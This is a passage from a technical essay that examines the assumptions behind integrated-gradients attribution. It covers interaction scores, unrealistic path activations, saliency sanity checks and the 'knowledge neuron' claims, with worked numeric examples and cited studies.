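Janizek and colleagues also compared how two models classify the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer classified it as positive, and the pair score for "not" and "bad" was positive although "bad" is negative. A simpler network classified it as negative, and its pair scores were mostly negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad".

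The score for a single variable, Γᵢᵢ, can include credit for interactions, although Janizek and colleagues interpret it as the main effect of variable i after subtracting its interactions. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), all four scores are 1.5. Applying IG twice moves only half of the joint credit into the cross-scores. The other 3 units count as "main effect", even though neither variable can produce any output without the other.

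ReLU networks have a further problem, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Without retraining the network, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx)), which gets closer to ReLU as β increases. The number of pairs can also become unmanageable, since 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs.

Another option is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature scores can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for group scores, but someone still has to find the right groups.

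For a pair of particular interest, four runs of the network can separate individual effects from joint ones. The runs use neither component, only the first, only the second, and both, with baseline values for whatever is missing. The joint effect is

F(both) − F(first) − F(second) + F(neither)

For the product at (2, 3), the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 6, so the entire 6 is a joint effect. For XOR, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so each input has an effect of 1 by itself and the joint effect is −2.

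### "The path tests the model as it is used"

Unrealistic activations along the path can create credit for behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

Return to the layer with h₁ = x and h₂ = x², but let the output be

G = h₁ + 10(h₂ − h₁²)²

On every real input the expression in brackets is zero, so the output is h₁. At x = 1, layer IG gives h₁ a score of −2.33 and h₂ a score of 3.33, because the expression isn't zero along the straight path layer IG uses. Conductance, which uses only real activations here, gives h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of 0.

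Staying on realistic activations doesn't always help, because the gradients there can still depend on unrealistic changes. If we remove the outer square, so that G = h₁ + 10(h₂ − h₁²), the output still equals h₁ on every real input, but conductance also gives extreme scores, −9 for h₁ and 10 for h₂. The gradient for h₁ measures how G would change if h₁ changed while h₂ stayed fixed, which no input to this network can make happen.

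Ahmad and colleagues recently found that later components in language models responded nearly linearly to a single neuron as its value varied between its value on a true statement and its value on the false counterpart. The responses flattened out when the neuron's value went past its value on the opposite statement.

A zero baseline can easily be outside this range. If a core neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero corresponds to λ = −2. A third of the path from 0 to 3 lies below both natural values, where Ahmad and colleagues no longer trust their linear rule. A path from 1 to 3 avoids this, but a realistic range for each neuron doesn't guarantee realistic combinations of activations.

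Some researchers bend the path to keep it closer to real data. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, point out that there is usually no word halfway between two word embeddings. They choose intermediate points close to the embeddings of actual words, and report better explanations on several sentiment-classification datasets. However, those words can still form a sentence that nobody would write.

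*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* bends the path for a different reason, to avoid regions where the output changes steeply. That can reduce misleading attributions caused by sharp changes, but a smooth region can still contain activations that never occur. In a hidden layer, a curved path also loses the consistency under rotation that Apollo Research used to justify the straight one.

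One way to check a path is to collect activations from many real inputs and find the ones nearest to each point on it. Large distances would suggest that the path passes through activations the network rarely produces. The researcher could then compare the gradients at the real activations with those on the path. If the gradients differ substantially, the scores shouldn't be used as evidence of how the network normally operates, even if several baselines give similar rankings.

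### "The score reflects what the network learned"

If attribution scores explain a trained network, they should change when we destroy what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after.

The result for IG depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The maps still looked very similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Rankings by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

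The image's outline still appears when the network is random because, with a black baseline, black pixels score zero in every network, while bright pixels tend to have large positive or negative scores. Suppose four pixels score 0, 0, 2 and −1 in the trained network and 0, 0, −2 and 1 in the random one. The absolute values are identical, although every nonzero effect has the opposite direction in the two networks.

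Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 to a companion paper with similar findings. They blamed the analysis for ignoring the scores' signs and including pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. With both problems corrected, the scores from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. They conceded that it was unclear how people viewing the maps would interpret the differences.

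This reply answers the objection that IG ignores the weights, but it doesn't justify the common practice of displaying absolute scores as a heat map. The same concern applies to hidden components, which researchers often rank by absolute score. A large activation can raise a component's rank regardless of what the later layers do.

Randomising the later layers and recomputing the ranking would measure how much of the original ranking comes from the activations alone. Janizek and colleagues report that Integrated Hessians pass tests of this kind. Passing shows only that the scores depend on the trained weights, not that they identify a mechanism.

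### "The score names a mechanism"

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to name components this way. The researchers studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on facts such as the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they wrote several prompts with the answer missing and used IG to score the MLP neurons by their contribution to the probability of the correct answer. About four neurons per fact scored highly on most of the prompts, and the researchers called these knowledge neurons.

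They then set the neurons' activations to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17%. When they instead chose neurons by the size of their activations, setting those activations to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

These experiments are good evidence that IG found neurons that influence the answers, but much weaker evidence that those neurons store the facts. Without them, the model still gave the answer about 71% of its original probability on average. The neurons could instead help to retrieve a fact stored elsewhere, or promote the right word in a certain kind of sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts and didn't explore how the neurons interact.

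Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that the methods used to locate and edit facts also work on grammatical behaviour, such as whether a model chooses "this" or "these" before a noun. Grammatical agreement isn't a fact about the world, so the name "knowledge neuron" fits this result poorly. They also found that edits to facts did not reliably carry over to the reverse relation or to synonyms. They conclude that the MLP weights store complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge.

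In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) report that different sets of neurons can store the same fact. If they are right, a small group of high-scoring neurons may be only one of several that can produce the answer.

Even correctly locating a behaviour may be of little use for editing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit. This suggests that the best place to change a behaviour isn't necessarily where it normally originates. They used causal tracing, a form of patching, instead of IG, so the result isn't evidence against IG specifically.

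Researchers still select neurons with IG and then change them. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues do this to reduce stereotyping in language models. ("Bias" in their title means social prejudice.) They look for neurons that make the model more certain about a person's demographic group when the prompt contains a word such as "nurturing". They set those neurons to a constant value and report that this reduces stereotyping while preserving the models' overall performance.

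A neuron can score highly without representing a stereotype. The method measures the model's certainty, not the reason for it, so a neuron that makes the model more confident about every answer would also score highly. Lin and colleagues could tell the two kinds of neuron apart by measuring their effect on multiple-choice questions unrelated to demographic groups.

Calling a component a "knowledge neuron" is a prediction about how it behaves on inputs other than those used to find it. To test this for Ireland's capital, a researcher could copy the neurons' activations from a prompt about France into a prompt about Ireland and see whether the answer changes from Dublin to Paris. If the neurons carry the identity of the capital, the copied activations should also change answers that depend on it, such as which river runs through the capital, but not answers about Ireland's currency or official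 languages.
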